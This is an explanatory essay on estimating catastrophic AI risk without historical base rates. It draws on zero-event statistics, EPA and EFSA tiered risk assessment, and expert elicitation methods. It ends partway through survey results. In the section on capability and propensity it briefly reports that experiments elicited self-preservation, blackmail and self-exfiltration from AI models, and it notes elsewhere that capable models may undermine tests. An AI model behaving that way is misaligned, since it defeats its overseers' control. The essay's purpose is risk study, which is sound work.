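# Staged Estimation of Catastrophic AI Risk Without Historical Base Rates

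## What can be said about the risk of an event that has never happened?

In a staged risk assessment, analysts start with structured expert judgement and a weighing of the available evidence. They go on to build a formal probabilistic model, which takes more work, only when a better estimate could change a decision. Public agencies codified this approach for contaminated sites and food safety. The same logic applies to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, which might help people carry out cyberattacks or biological attacks, or might escape human control.

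Most risk estimates use a base rate, which is how often an event has happened among comparable cases. Cyberattacks are common enough to have one. Biological attacks are rare, so there are few to count, and catastrophic loss of control has never happened. A count of zero still provides some information, but how much depends on choices the analyst has to make before looking at any data.

### Three questions

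Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, gave the definition of risk that analysts still use. A risk analysis answers three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and how bad would it be? The answers form a list of scenarios (chains of events that end in harm), each with its probability and damage, and Kaplan and Garrick define risk as the whole list.

They objected to the common formula "probability times consequence". A one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people and the certain death of one person both equal one expected death, but hardly anyone would treat them as the same risk. They also separated risk from hazard, which is only a source of danger. The ocean is a hazard, but crossing it in a liner is much less risky than crossing it in a rowboat because the liner is a safeguard.

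The definition is still in use. *Quantitative Risk Analysis* (Paté-Cornell, 2025) cites it for numerical analysis, as opposed to assessments that end in adjectives such as "small". The glossary of *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey that more than 100 experts helped to produce, gives a shorter version, defining risk as the combination of the probability and severity of a harm.

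Critics of a 1975 American study of reactor accidents objected that a list of scenarios can never be complete, and that the scenario to worry about is the one nobody wrote down. Kaplan and Garrick answered by adding a row labelled "other" to the list. The probability of that row is unknown, but analysts have one piece of evidence about it, which is that nothing in it has happened yet. So even for known hazards, a complete risk analysis has to assign a probability to something with no past cases.

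### Comparable to what?

A base rate needs a reference class, the set of cases that count as comparable. An aircraft belongs to the classes of all aircraft, aircraft of the same make, and planes that one airline flew last year, and each class has a different crash rate. The choice is much wider for a new AI model, because the class could be all software ever released, every general-purpose model of the past few years, or only models that can work unattended for days.

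The reference class problem is that different ways of classifying an event yield different probabilities for it. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that this affects both the view that equates probability with frequency and its rivals, including the view that probability is a degree of belief. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) holds that there is no real problem, because people construct probabilities when they build a model of the world, and different classifications should be expected to give different numbers. On this view, a model should be judged by its calibration, which is roughly whether the things it puts at 10% happen about one time in ten.

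That seems a good answer for rain or routine cyberattacks, where outcomes occur daily and a badly chosen reference class soon leads to noticeably bad predictions. It helps much less with a catastrophe that can perhaps happen only once, because nobody will be able to collect a hundred AI catastrophes forecast at 1% and check whether one of them occurred.

### Twenty-five years without an event

Suppose a hazard has existed for 25 years without causing a disaster. If the annual probability of disaster is p, and the years are independent, the chance of 25 years without one is (1 − p)²⁵. This chance is 5% when p is 11.3%, and lower when p is higher, so statisticians call 11.3% the upper 95% confidence bound on p. The "rule of three" gives nearly the same figure by dividing three by the number of trials, which here gives 12%. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch,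 Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who report no complications, for samples above 30.

Twelve percent is an upper bound, though, not an estimate. Bayesian statistics produces an estimate by combining the record with a prior, which describes what the analyst believed before seeing the record. A convenient family of priors has two parameters, a and b, and works as if the analyst had already seen a events in a + b years. After n years without an event, the estimated probability of an event in the next year is a / (a + b + n).

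The French mathematician Laplace in effect set both numbers to one, which makes every value of p equally likely at the start. The Jeffreys prior, which many statisticians prefer, sets both to one half. The last row of the table shows an invented analyst who starts with an estimate of one in a thousand and holds it as firmly as if it came from 100 years of observation.

| Method | Calculation | Annual probability |
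|---|---|---|
| Observed frequency | 0/25 | 0% |
| Rule of three (upper bound) | 3/25 | 12% |
| Laplace's rule | 1/27 | 3.7% |
| Jeffreys prior | 0.5/26 | 1.9% |
| Prior of 1 in 1,000, worth 100 years | 0.1/125 | 0.08% |

Every row uses the same record. Laplace's rule and the Jeffreys prior are both treated as neutral starting points, yet the estimate from Laplace's rule is about twice as high. Over the next ten years, Laplace's rule implies a 28% chance of at least one disaster and the Jeffreys prior implies a 15% chance.

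Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, use a medical example to show how much the estimate can depend on the prior. Radiologists know that an old contrast agent causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. None of the first 167 patients given a new agent has a reaction. The rule of three puts the risk at no more than 1.8%. An analyst who starts from the old agent's record gets an estimate of 0.022%, about eighty times lower. Winkler and colleagues argue that the supposedly neutral priors are unrealistic here, because they place half their weight on a reaction rate above 50%, which no doctor would believe. They advise using a prior that reflects real knowledge. This is sound advice, but loss of control has no earlier record like the old agent's, so the prior has to come from argument and expert opinion.

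Choosing the upper bound to be cautious can also make a danger look less likely. Winkler and colleagues describe a newborn, the daughter of one of them, who was the first to test positive for a rare metabolic disorder after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the rule of three's upper bound for the test's false-alarm rate gave her a 1.8% chance of having the disorder, while using their best estimate of that rate gave 5.3%.

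Upper bounds also mislead when analysts combine them. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that their pessimism compounds. If an attack needs three independent steps, and each has the clean 25-year record above, multiplying the three upper bounds gives a result more than thirty times higher than multiplying the three Laplace estimates.

A clean record is also weak evidence that the rate is low, which is what people want to establish for catastrophes. Lowering the rule-of-three bound to one in a thousand per year would take 3,000 years without an event. Laboratory tests of AI models have the same problem. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) calculates that with a true failure rate of one in a thousand, 95% of 50-trial batches should contain no failures. In the experiment, all 30 batches at that rate had none. A developer who saw only those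 results could not tell whether the model fails rarely or never, but at that rate it would fail about a thousand times in a million requests.

### When the hazard changes

All these figures assume that the probability of disaster was the same each year. That assumption is hard to defend for AI, because the systems of 25 years ago could not have done most of what worries people now.

The assumption matters a great deal. Suppose the underlying rate doubles every year. The early years then add little evidence, and all 25 together are equivalent to about two years at the latest rate (1 + ½ + ¼ and so on). The 95% bound for the latest year rises from about 11% to about 78%, and the bound for the coming year is about 95%, so the clean record rules out almost nothing. Nobody has shown that the hazard from AI follows such a curve, and better safeguards could reduce it, but the record alone cannot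 establish whether the hazard is rising or falling.

The reference class problem also arises, in a cruder form, when choosing which year to start counting from. Counting from the beginnings of AI research in the 1950s gives about 70 years without a catastrophe, and Laplace's rule then puts the risk for the next year at 1.4%. Counting only the last three years, on the grounds that earlier systems were too weak to matter, raises it to 20%. The starting year changes the estimate more than the choice between Laplace and Jeffreys did.

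### Randomness and ignorance

Risk analysts divide uncertainty into two kinds. Aleatory uncertainty comes from randomness, as in the roll of a die. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and more research can in principle reduce it.

Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, illustrates the mixture with a die of which someone has seen only three faces. One has a star and two are blank. A third of the visible faces have a star, so 1/3 is a fair guess for the chance of rolling one. Only one of the six faces certainly has a star, so the evidence positively supports no more than 1/6. Up to four faces might have one, so the chance could be as high as 4/6. Lohn calls the 1/6 "Belief" and the 4/6 "Plausibility", terms from an established branch of mathematics. The gap between them comes entirely from ignorance of the hidden faces, and seeing those faces would reduce the three answers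 to one.

Most of the possible outcomes of AI are unknown. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) gives several reasons: there is little historical data, outside researchers often lack access to the models, and developers train these systems on data instead of designing each component, so they have no blueprint that explains what a model will do. Models may also behave differently outside the laboratory.

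Experts' estimates reflect this ignorance. Lohn cites a study in which a "concerned" group put the chance of an AI-induced existential catastrophe at 25% and a "skeptical" group put it at 0.1%, a 250-fold difference. Some of that difference is real disagreement about the world, but Lohn suspects that some of it arises because people interpret the question differently, with one person reporting how strong the evidence is and another reporting a best guess, as with the 1/6 and the 1/3.

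### What a model can do and what it might cause

AI catastrophes fall into two groups that need different evidence. Misuse is harm that people intentionally cause with an AI system. Estimating its risk requires evidence about how many attackers there are, what they want, what they could already do without AI, and who would stop them. Loss of control is unintended harm from AI systems acting outside human control. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for cases where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible, which excludes the everyday misbehaviour of current systems.

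In both groups, people often report a model's capability as if it were the risk. Touzet and colleagues object that capabilities are sources of risk, and that a test score is an input to a risk model, never its output. A high score on a hacking test does not give the number of attacks per year or the damage from each, which also depend on who can reach the model, which targets they choose, and how good the defences are. In Kaplan and Garrick's terms, the capability is a hazard, and the risk also depends on the safeguards against it.

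Bengio and colleagues make the same separation for loss of control. A system would need the capability to undermine human control, a propensity to do so, and a deployment that gives it the opportunity. Evidence on propensity has grown. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists attempted self-preservation, blackmail and self-exfiltration (a model's attempt to copy itself out of its developer's hands) among behaviours that controlled experiments have produced under specific circumstances. These possible early warnings are reason for more concern, but they don't supply a base rate, because nobody knows how often such behaviour would lead to a disaster outside an experiment. The document still lists the likelihood of loss of control as a research priority.

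### Estimate, give a range, or decline

People who accept all of this still disagree about what to do next, and the positions come down to roughly three.

One approach is to estimate the risk anyway and revise the estimate as evidence arrives. Kaplan and Garrick defended this on principle. They used "frequency" for what repeated trials measure and "probability" for a degree of confidence, which they calibrated against a lottery. Someone who gives a catastrophe a 2% probability is as confident of it as of drawing one of 20 marked tickets from a thousand. Such an estimate is meaningful even without past cases, and when data are insufficient, they wrote, "there is nothing else one can do but use probability." Touzet and colleagues want developers to build quantified scenarios for AI and update them as test results and incidents come in. The weak point is the prior, because revision corrects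 a bad one only if informative evidence arrives in time, and another year without a catastrophe barely changes the estimate.

Another approach is to give only ranges or bands. Lohn would have experts split their confidence into certainty that the catastrophe will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. An estimate of 25% might stand for 25% certainty that it will happen and 75% that it won't, or for 0.1% and 0.3%, with the remaining 99.6% ignorance. A policymaker should treat those two cases very differently, but the single number doesn't show which one the expert meant. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a related framework that replaces point probabilities with banded risk levels and written assumptions. It also reports that there is no consensus yet on the state of the art. Ranges represent ignorance better than single numbers do,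 but they can be too wide to use. In Lohn's second case, the range runs from 0.1% to 99.7%.

The last approach is to decline to give probabilities. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) make what is probably the best argument for this in *Dark Speculation*, although they don't adopt the position. They sort possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined, and those that nobody has imagined. A regulator who assesses a new drug knows what liver damage looks like and only has to find out how often the drug causes it. With frontier AI, some of the possible harms are unknown, and probability loses much of its meaning when no one can say what the outcomes are. *Dark Speculation* proposes having one team write detailed scenarios and insurance underwriters put numbers on them. Other critics hold that probabilities of AI catastrophe are too unreliable to guide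 policy. Bengio and colleagues also give no probability for loss of control, calling its likelihood uncertain and its severity potentially extreme.

A government that allows a model's release without estimating the risk has still acted as if the risk were low enough. Kaplan and Garrick gave a sharper reply to critics of nuclear power. They argued that the alternatives to reactors also have unlisted scenarios, so an incomplete list of scenarios can't by itself favour one option over another. This argument works if the unknowns on each side are about the same size, which is far from obvious when the choice is between releasing a powerful AI model and holding it back for six months.

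## How does a staged assessment work, and when should it go further?

A detailed procedure for staged assessment comes from Superfund, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) programme for cleaning up hazardous waste sites. EPA's *Risk Assessment Guidance for Superfund* (2001) divides the work into three tiers because a complex analysis takes more time and money than a simple one and is harder to explain to the public. The complex analysis may not be warranted if it is unlikely to affect what the people in charge decide.

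### From one number to a distribution

Assessors first define the problem, write a workplan and collect data. In Tier 1, they calculate a point estimate, which is a single number. To estimate the dose from a contaminated well, they multiply the concentration of the chemical by the litres a person drinks each day, the days per year and the number of years. They then divide by body weight and by the period over which they average the dose. EPA's default values for a resident are two litres a day, 350 days a year, 30 years and a body weight of 70 kilograms.

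Suppose the water contains 0.01 milligrams per litre of a hypothetical chemical. Averaged over a 70-year life, the dose is about 0.00012 milligrams per kilogram of body weight per day. If each milligram per kilogram per day adds 0.1 to the lifetime risk of cancer, the resident's added risk is about 12 in a million.

Assessors deliberately set some of these inputs high. Two litres and 30 years are high-end values, and for the concentration they use the upper 95% confidence limit on the average. When they are unsure about an input, they often pick a value more likely to overestimate the risk than to underestimate it. They don't set every input to its worst value, though. Body weight, for example, stays at the average. They aim to estimate the highest exposure that anyone could reasonably expect at the site.

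The assessors compare the result with a level of concern, which for Superfund is a range from 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 10,000. If they have high confidence in the estimate, the site may need no further action if it is clearly below the range, and a cleanup is supported if it is clearly above. The estimate for the invented well falls inside the range, so EPA advises against ending the assessment there if confidence in the number is low.

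After each tier, the assessors meet the risk manager, the official responsible for the site, at a "scientific/management decision point". The manager decides whether the assessment is good enough to support a decision and, if it isn't, whether a higher tier or better data in the current one would bring enough benefit to justify the effort. A sensitivity analysis helps with this choice by changing one input at a time to see how much the risk changes. In the well example, halving the years of exposure halves the risk, so a cheap survey of how long people live in the area might be more useful than an elaborate model.

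Tier 2 usually means a Monte Carlo simulation. Assessors replace some of the single values with probability distributions, and a computer repeatedly draws a random value from each and recalculates the risk. The result shows how risk varies across the population. EPA recommends the 95th percentile as a starting point for decisions, within a range from the 90th to the 99.9th. The manager also checks where the Tier 1 estimate falls on the new distribution. If it falls outside the 90th to 99.9th percentile range, the assessors may need to review the inputs to both calculations.

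Tier 3 uses more advanced methods, such as a two-dimensional Monte Carlo simulation, which separates real differences between people from what the assessors don't know, such as how much water the average resident drinks. The simulation repeats the Tier 2 calculation for many possible values of the unknown average, which puts confidence limits around the risk at each percentile.

A higher tier doesn't always improve an assessment. EPA warns that probabilistic analysis can give a false sense of accuracy when data are sparse, and that assessors may have to leave the process if nobody can reduce the uncertainty. The tiers are also flexible, so assessors can use a Tier 3 method for one troublesome input. EPA considers it "far more important" to deliberate and keep a record than to tie each method to a tier.

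Companies that may have to pay for a cleanup sometimes carry out the probabilistic analysis themselves. When they do, they must get EPA to approve a workplan before they start and submit enough detail for others to reproduce the results. This makes it harder to try several models and report only the most convenient answer. The rule is also relevant to AI, where developers assess their own products.

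### Probabilities that rest on judgement

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which gives scientific advice on food risks in the European Union, also lets its experts choose how much effort to spend. *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments* (Benford, Halldorsson and colleagues, 2018) describes levels of refinement that are "analogous to" tiers. EFSA's online tutorial, *Uncertainty Analysis Guidance*, adds that the analysis should be proportionate to the problem and fit the agreed time and resources.

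The main difference from Superfund is when assessors start using probabilities. An EPA assessor in Tier 1 mostly describes confidence in words and may not use probability distributions until Tier 2. Benford and colleagues want experts to put a probability on as much of the uncertainty as they can from the start, even if that probability rests on judgement. In an urgent assessment, the experts can evaluate all the uncertainties together in one step. With more time, they can split the problem into parts, question more experts, or replace judgement with calculation.

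*The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis* (Benford, Halldorsson and colleagues, 2018) gives reasons for preferring numbers to verbal descriptions. Verbal descriptions are ambiguous, and they often imply a judgement about what is acceptable, which decision-makers should make. Many decisions also depend on comparing quantities, such as how much of a substance people eat and how much is harmful.

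During a trial of the method, some people objected that numbers require extensive data. According to the guidance, experts can give a probability for any well-defined question if they have at least some relevant evidence. A question is well defined if someone could describe a study or procedure that would, in principle, answer it. "Will AI cause a catastrophe?" does not meet this definition. "Will a model released in 2027 help someone carry out an attack that kills more than 10,000 people by 2030?" comes closer, although the assessors would still have to define "help".

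Experts don't have to give an exact probability. They can say that it is below 5%, or choose from a standard scale of nine bands. The lowest band, "almost impossible", runs from 0% to 1%, which is too coarse for catastrophes because it includes both 1 in 200 and 1 in 1,000,000. Experts may use narrower ranges instead. If they can't rule out any part of the scale, Benford and colleagues tell them to report the answer as inconclusive. They must also describe in words any uncertainty they couldn't quantify. The analysis can't cover unknown unknowns. An EFSA-style probability would therefore leave out much of what Kaplan and Garrick put in the row labelled "other".

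### Three stages for AI

A version for frontier AI can combine the two approaches, taking the decision points from EPA and the early use of probability from EFSA.

Stage 1 consists of expert judgement and weight of evidence, which means gathering, weighing and combining different kinds of evidence on a question. EFSA has separate guidance on this. For AI, a small group might review test results, incident reports and what is known about possible attackers. Each member then gives a probability range for a specified event, with reasons.

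In Stage 2, analysts break the event into a few steps and give each a band. For a misuse scenario, the steps might be that someone makes a serious attempt, that the attempt would succeed with the model's help, and that the safeguards fail to stop it. Multiplying the bands gives a range for the whole scenario and shows which step contributes most of the uncertainty. When setting each band, analysts have to assume that the earlier steps have happened, because attackers who make a serious attempt may also be better at getting past safeguards.

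In Stage 3, analysts use a formal model, such as a fault tree (a diagram of the combinations of failures that lead to an accident) or a Bayesian network (a set of linked variables in which evidence about one changes the probabilities of others). They can give the inputs full probability distributions, represent dependencies between them, and simulate the result.

A staged assessment of AI risk starts with less to work from than EPA's. Tier 1 at a waste site already has measured concentrations and an accepted equation, but AI risk has no comparable equation. Expert judgement can also be demanding to obtain. EPA's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment Methods and Case Studies* (2014) groups formal expert elicitations on air pollution and sea-level rise with two-dimensional Monte Carlo studies, and Benford and colleagues note that formal elicitation takes significant time and resources. A first stage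 for AI would have to use a lighter procedure and keep formal elicitation for the judgements that matter most.

No AI standard, developer or regulator appears to prescribe this sequence, so it adapts methods from other fields. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that standards bodies wrote most existing AI risk standards for narrow systems, before general-purpose models appeared. It also reports that the proper use and limits of expert elicitation for frontier AI remain underexplored.

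The nearest parallel is the safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025; working-group chairs Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake). The code is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, according to the *Code of Practice Explorer* from the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit. Signatories agree to run "lighter-touch" tests at chosen points, such as when training reaches a certain amount of computing power. The results can lead to a broader or deeper assessment.

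This resembles a staged assessment, but signatories cannot stop early. They must complete a full assessment before they put a model on the market, although they can reuse earlier work that is still appropriate. The full assessment includes modelling each systemic risk (roughly, each large-scale risk to society) and estimating its probability and severity. A less advanced method is enough only if it can "conclusively" rule the risk out. The Code accepts a one-word estimate such as "moderate", whereas a Superfund assessor can stop after a simple calculation but has to produce a number. In the Code, a risk "tier" is a level of risk that a model has reached, not a stage of assessment, and developers define it mainly by what the model can do.

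Developers' own policies mostly rely on capability thresholds. Ziosi and colleagues report that when a model crosses a threshold, some companies would halt its release and others would apply stricter safeguards. These policies increase protection in steps, which is different from increasing the depth of the analysis. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer's policy a score of 9% for its risk-modelling method, partly because the policy did not explicitly estimate the probability and size of each harm.

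### When the first estimate is enough

To illustrate the stopping rule with invented numbers, suppose that delaying a release causes a loss of 1 unit and would prevent a catastrophe that causes a loss of 10,000 units. The expected loss from releasing the model is 10,000 times the probability of catastrophe, so the break-even probability is 1 in 10,000. Delay has the lower expected loss only when the probability is above that point. The table shows three possible results of a first stage.

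| First-stage range | Expected cost of release | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 50,000 | 0.01 to 0.2 | Release |
| 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 100 | 5 to 100 | Delay |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 to 10 | Consider another stage |

The top two ranges each span a factor of 20, but narrowing them wouldn't change the decision. The break-even point falls within the bottom range, so a better estimate there might change it.

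The break-even point depends on value judgements as well as facts. If the catastrophe would cost 100,000 units, the break-even point moves to 1 in 100,000, and the top range includes it too. If delay would only halve the probability of catastrophe, the break-even point moves to 1 in 5,000. Analysts can show how such changes affect the result, but decision-makers should set the costs, unless a law or company policy already fixes a risk threshold.

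The rule also treats the ranges as certain, which they never are. Suppose the experts who gave the top range are only 99% sure of it, and see a 1% chance that the true probability is 1 in 50. That 1% alone adds 2 units to the expected loss from release (0.01 × 10,000/50), which makes delay the better choice. When the possible loss is this large, probabilities outside the range can matter more than those inside it. Benford and colleagues ask experts to state the probability that their range contains the true value, and the rule is hard to apply to catastrophes without that figure.

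### What a better estimate is worth

A range that straddles the break-even point is a reason to consider more analysis, but the analysis still has to be worth the time and resources it takes. Suppose that after the first stage, the experts give 80% credence to a catastrophe probability of 1 in 100,000 and 20% to 1 in 1,000. The expected loss from release would be 0.1 units in the first case and 10 in the second, for a weighted average of 2.08. The loss from delay is 1 unit, so without more information the better choice is to delay.

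Now suppose a perfect study could reveal which probability is right. It would have an 80% chance of finding the lower one, and the developer would then release the model at an expected cost of 0.1. It would have a 20% chance of finding the higher one, and the developer would then delay at a cost of 1. The expected cost with the study is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.28, compared with 1 without it. The study is therefore worth up to 0.72 units, all from avoiding an unnecessary delay.

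Real studies are sometimes wrong, so the next table assumes a study that reports one of the two probabilities and has the same chance of being right whichever one is true.

| Chance that the study is right | Expected cost with the study | Value of the study |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.00 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| 99% | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| 100% | 0.28 | 0.72 |

The 70% study is more accurate than a coin toss, but it has no value here because the developer would delay whatever the result. If it reports the lower probability, the credence in the higher one falls from 20% to about 10%, but the expected loss from release is then 1.06, still more than the loss from delay. In this example, a study has to be right more than about 71% of the time to have any value. The 90% study would be worth doing if it took 0.3 units of money and waiting time combined, but not if it took 0.5.

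This is EPA's rule in numerical form. A range that falls on both sides of the threshold therefore doesn't automatically justify a formal model, particularly for loss of control, where the extra calculation might add little evidence.

A short decomposition can show where better evidence would help. Suppose the analysts in Stage 2 put the chance of a serious attempt at 20% to 50%, the chance that it would succeed with the model's help at 5% to 10%, and the chance that the safeguards fail at 0.1% to 2%. Multiplying the low ends gives 1 in 100,000, and multiplying the high ends gives 1 in 1,000. Learning the exact chance of either an attempt or success could not bring the whole range below 1 in 10,000. But if tests showed that the safeguards fail no more than 0.15% of the time, the top of the range would fall to about 1 in 13,000. Showing this would take about 2,000 independent attempts with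 no failure, by the rule of three, under conditions like those that real attackers would face. The developer could commission those tests without modeling everything else.

### Which way does the first estimate err?

Stopping early is safe only if the first stage errs on the high side. An estimate that is too high usually leads to a second look, which can correct it, but one that is too low ends the assessment before anyone does the work that would have exposed the mistake.

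Besides the high-end inputs that EPA uses, toxicology regulators often apply a default factor of 100 to allow for differences in sensitivity between animals and people and from one person to another. Benford and colleagues add that before EFSA adopts a standard procedure, its experts should determine whether it is cautious enough for the whole class of products. This calibration justifies reusing the procedure without repeating the analysis each time.

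An AI assessment has much less basis for stopping early. Ziosi and colleagues explain that tests may give a model less computing time, fewer attempts or poorer tools than its users will have, so a low score may understate what the model can do. Small changes in a prompt can also change the score, and more capable models may undermine the tests' accuracy. On the other hand, tests could overstate how well a model will do outside the laboratory, because real tasks are messier than test tasks. Nobody knows how these errors balance out, so the first estimate could be too high or too low.

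Cautious inputs are also harder to choose for AI risk than for a contaminated well. More polluted water always means a higher dose, so a toxicologist knows which way to err. A cautious assessor of misuse might assume that attackers are already highly skilled. That raises the baseline risk (the risk without the AI system) but may lower the estimated uplift (the risk the system adds). The newborn's test result in the previous section had the same problem, because a cautious figure for false alarms made the disorder look less likely.

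If assessors were pessimistic about everything, almost no model would pass the first stage, so it would save little work. For example, under the rule of three, it would take 30,000 years without a catastrophe to bring the upper bound on the annual probability of one down to 1 in 10,000.

A safety margin is a more moderate remedy. Signatories to the Code must include one that allows for weak testing, later improvements in capability, and safeguards that people get around. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers often omit such margins when they apply their own thresholds. With toxicology's factor of 100, a model in the release example could pass only if the top of its range were below 1 in 1,000,000. The model in the first row of the table, whose range reaches 1 in 50,000, would no longer pass. But nobody has calibrated that factor for AI, and without past catastrophes to compare against,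 it is hard to see how anyone could do so directly.

Stopping early is therefore easier to justify when the decision is to delay release. In this example, a mistaken delay causes a loss of 1 unit, while a mistaken release could cause a loss of 10,000. Release after the first stage seems reasonable mainly when a model plainly can't do something that the scenario requires, and better tools or more attempts wouldn't change that. For example, assessors don't need a fault tree to establish that a small translation model can't run a long cyberattack, but it is much harder to make the same argument about a frontier model.

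A formal model that relies on the same weak tests will still contain their errors. If nobody can improve the inputs, the decision-maker may have to choose while the range still includes the break-even point. With the two probabilities used above, the decision would be to delay even if the experts give the higher one only a 10% chance of being right.

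## How is expert judgement turned into a number?

The examples about releasing or delaying a model took the experts' probabilities as given. In a real assessment, someone has to choose the experts, write the question, decide whether the experts may talk to one another, and combine answers that can differ by a factor of a hundred or more. Structured ways of doing this are called expert elicitation. The best-known procedures differ mainly in how much the experts interact and whether their answers count equally.

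### Delphi

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. Experts answer a questionnaire separately and anonymously. The organisers then show everyone the spread of answers and the reasons behind them, and each expert can revise their answers. The process usually runs for two or three rounds.

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) questioned 272 experts in three rounds for MIT and the University of Queensland. They chose this method partly because its anonymity makes people less likely to defer to whoever has the most status. The rounds also remove disagreements that arose only because people understood a definition differently. But some people move towards the middle simply because they can see where it is, so agreement in the last round is weaker evidence than the same agreement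 would have been in the first.

### IDEA

The IDEA protocol is a modified Delphi procedure whose name stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Experts study the question and each write down a private estimate. They then see one another's figures, discuss them, and privately give second estimates, which the analysts combine with a formula. The experts use the discussion to share evidence and clear up ambiguous wording, and they don't have to agree.

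For a quantity, such as the number of serious attacks per year, each expert answers four questions:

1. What is the lowest plausible value?
2. What is the highest?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you that the true value lies between your low and high figures?

Experts give the lowest and highest values first so that they don't fix on a best guess and then add a little on each side. The fourth answer, their confidence in the range, lets analysts put everyone's ranges on the same scale. Suppose an expert gives a low of 2, a high of 12 and a best guess of 6, with 60% confidence. To turn this into a 90% range, analysts can multiply the distance from the best guess to each end by 90/60, or 1.5, which gives a range from 0 to 15. When the question is the probability of a single event, the protocol normally drops the fourth part, because it is hard to say what confidence in a range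 of probabilities would mean.

In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) tried IDEA on one step of a cyberattack. They told security experts that a criminal group had a 25% chance of creating working malware without AI. They showed the experts five hacking tasks of increasing difficulty and asked how that chance would change if a model could solve each one. The experts had 7.5 minutes to make a first estimate, five to discuss it and 2.5 to revise it. Their answers implied a 30–35% chance with the models of the time, and 40–65% with a model that could solve the hardest tasks.

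Only seven experts answered every question, and Murray and colleagues had to discard two people's answers because they had misread the question. That is a lot of misreading for a narrow, carefully worded question put to specialists in a live workshop. A survey of thousands of people has no live discussion in which researchers could discover such mistakes.

### Cooke's classical model

Delphi and IDEA studies usually give every expert the same weight. The mathematician Roger Cooke's "classical model" gives more weight to experts who do well on seed questions, whose answers the analysts know but the experts don't.

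For each question, an expert gives low, middle and high estimates, meant as the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. If the expert is well calibrated, about 5% of the true answers will fall below the low estimates, 45% between low and middle, 45% between middle and high, and 5% above the high estimates. The calibration score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would miss this pattern by at least as much by chance. With N seed questions, observed shares s and expected shares p, the score is the probability that a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom exceeds 2N × Σ s ln(s/p).

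The score falls very quickly when too many answers lie outside an expert's ranges. With 20 seed questions, and hits and misses split evenly between the high and low sides, an expert whose ranges contain 18 answers scores 1. The score drops to about 0.10 with 14 answers inside the ranges, and to about one in a million with eight.

Experts also get a separate information score, which is higher when their ranges are narrower. The analysts multiply this by the calibration score to get each expert's weight, and they give no weight to anyone whose calibration score falls below a cutoff. Information scores usually differ by much smaller factors than calibration scores, so an expert can't make up for poor calibration by giving narrow ranges. The final estimate is a weighted average of the experts' probability distributions.

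Cooke's method is attractive for AI because confident people disagree and nobody knows whom to believe. But seed questions are hard to find. A panel on food poisoning can use past outbreaks, whereas there are no past AI catastrophes to ask about. An AI panel could instead predict next year's cybercrime losses or test scores, but this would help only if skill at those predictions carries over to rare events, which is a separate problem. Jackson and colleagues list the difficulty of getting well-calibrated figures from experts among the obstacles to formal models of AI risk. None of the large exercises described below uses Cooke's method to weight its panel.

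### Five experts, three answers

Suppose five experts put the probability of some catastrophe at 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 5% and 25%. The arithmetic mean is the ordinary average, the geometric mean is the fifth root of their product, and the median is the middle estimate. The last two columns of the table show what happens when one expert's estimate becomes more extreme.

| Pooling rule | Result | Lowest estimate falls to 0.0001% | Highest estimate doubles to 50% |
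|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 6.2% | 6.2% | 11.2% |
| Median | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Geometric mean | 0.66% | 0.26% | 0.76% |

The arithmetic mean of the five answers is over nine times their geometric mean. The highest answer contributes five of the arithmetic mean's 6.2 percentage points. The geometric mean is much more sensitive to low estimates, and a single answer of zero makes it zero. The median stays the same however extreme the highest and lowest answers are.

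The right way to combine the estimates depends on why the experts disagree. If one of the five has the correct theory and nobody knows which, the arithmetic mean is right, since there is a one-in-five chance that the probability really is 25%. If all five are reading the same evidence and each is off by some random factor, the geometric mean cancels the errors better. The first case seems closer to the truth for AI catastrophe. An expected-loss calculation like the one in the release example also needs an average over the possibilities, and a median can leave out the possibility that matters most. But the arithmetic mean gives whoever chose the panel a lot of influence over the result, because adding one more very worried person can raise it by several points. Publishing the individual answers lets readers check how much each person affects the mean.

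The effect is large in real surveys too. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports the answers of 1,321 AI researchers to a 2023 survey question about human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. The median was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The geometric mean would be zero because some respondents answered 0%.

### What the panels estimated

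The MIT and Queensland study covered 24 kinds of AI risk. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. They distributed 100 percentage points across five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, assuming that companies and governments would take no new AI-specific measures. The average probability of catastrophe by 2030 was at least 10% for 18 of the risks. It was highest for dangerous capabilities (21.5%) and for weapons and cyberattacks (21.0%). With "pragmatic" safeguards, both fell to about 12%.

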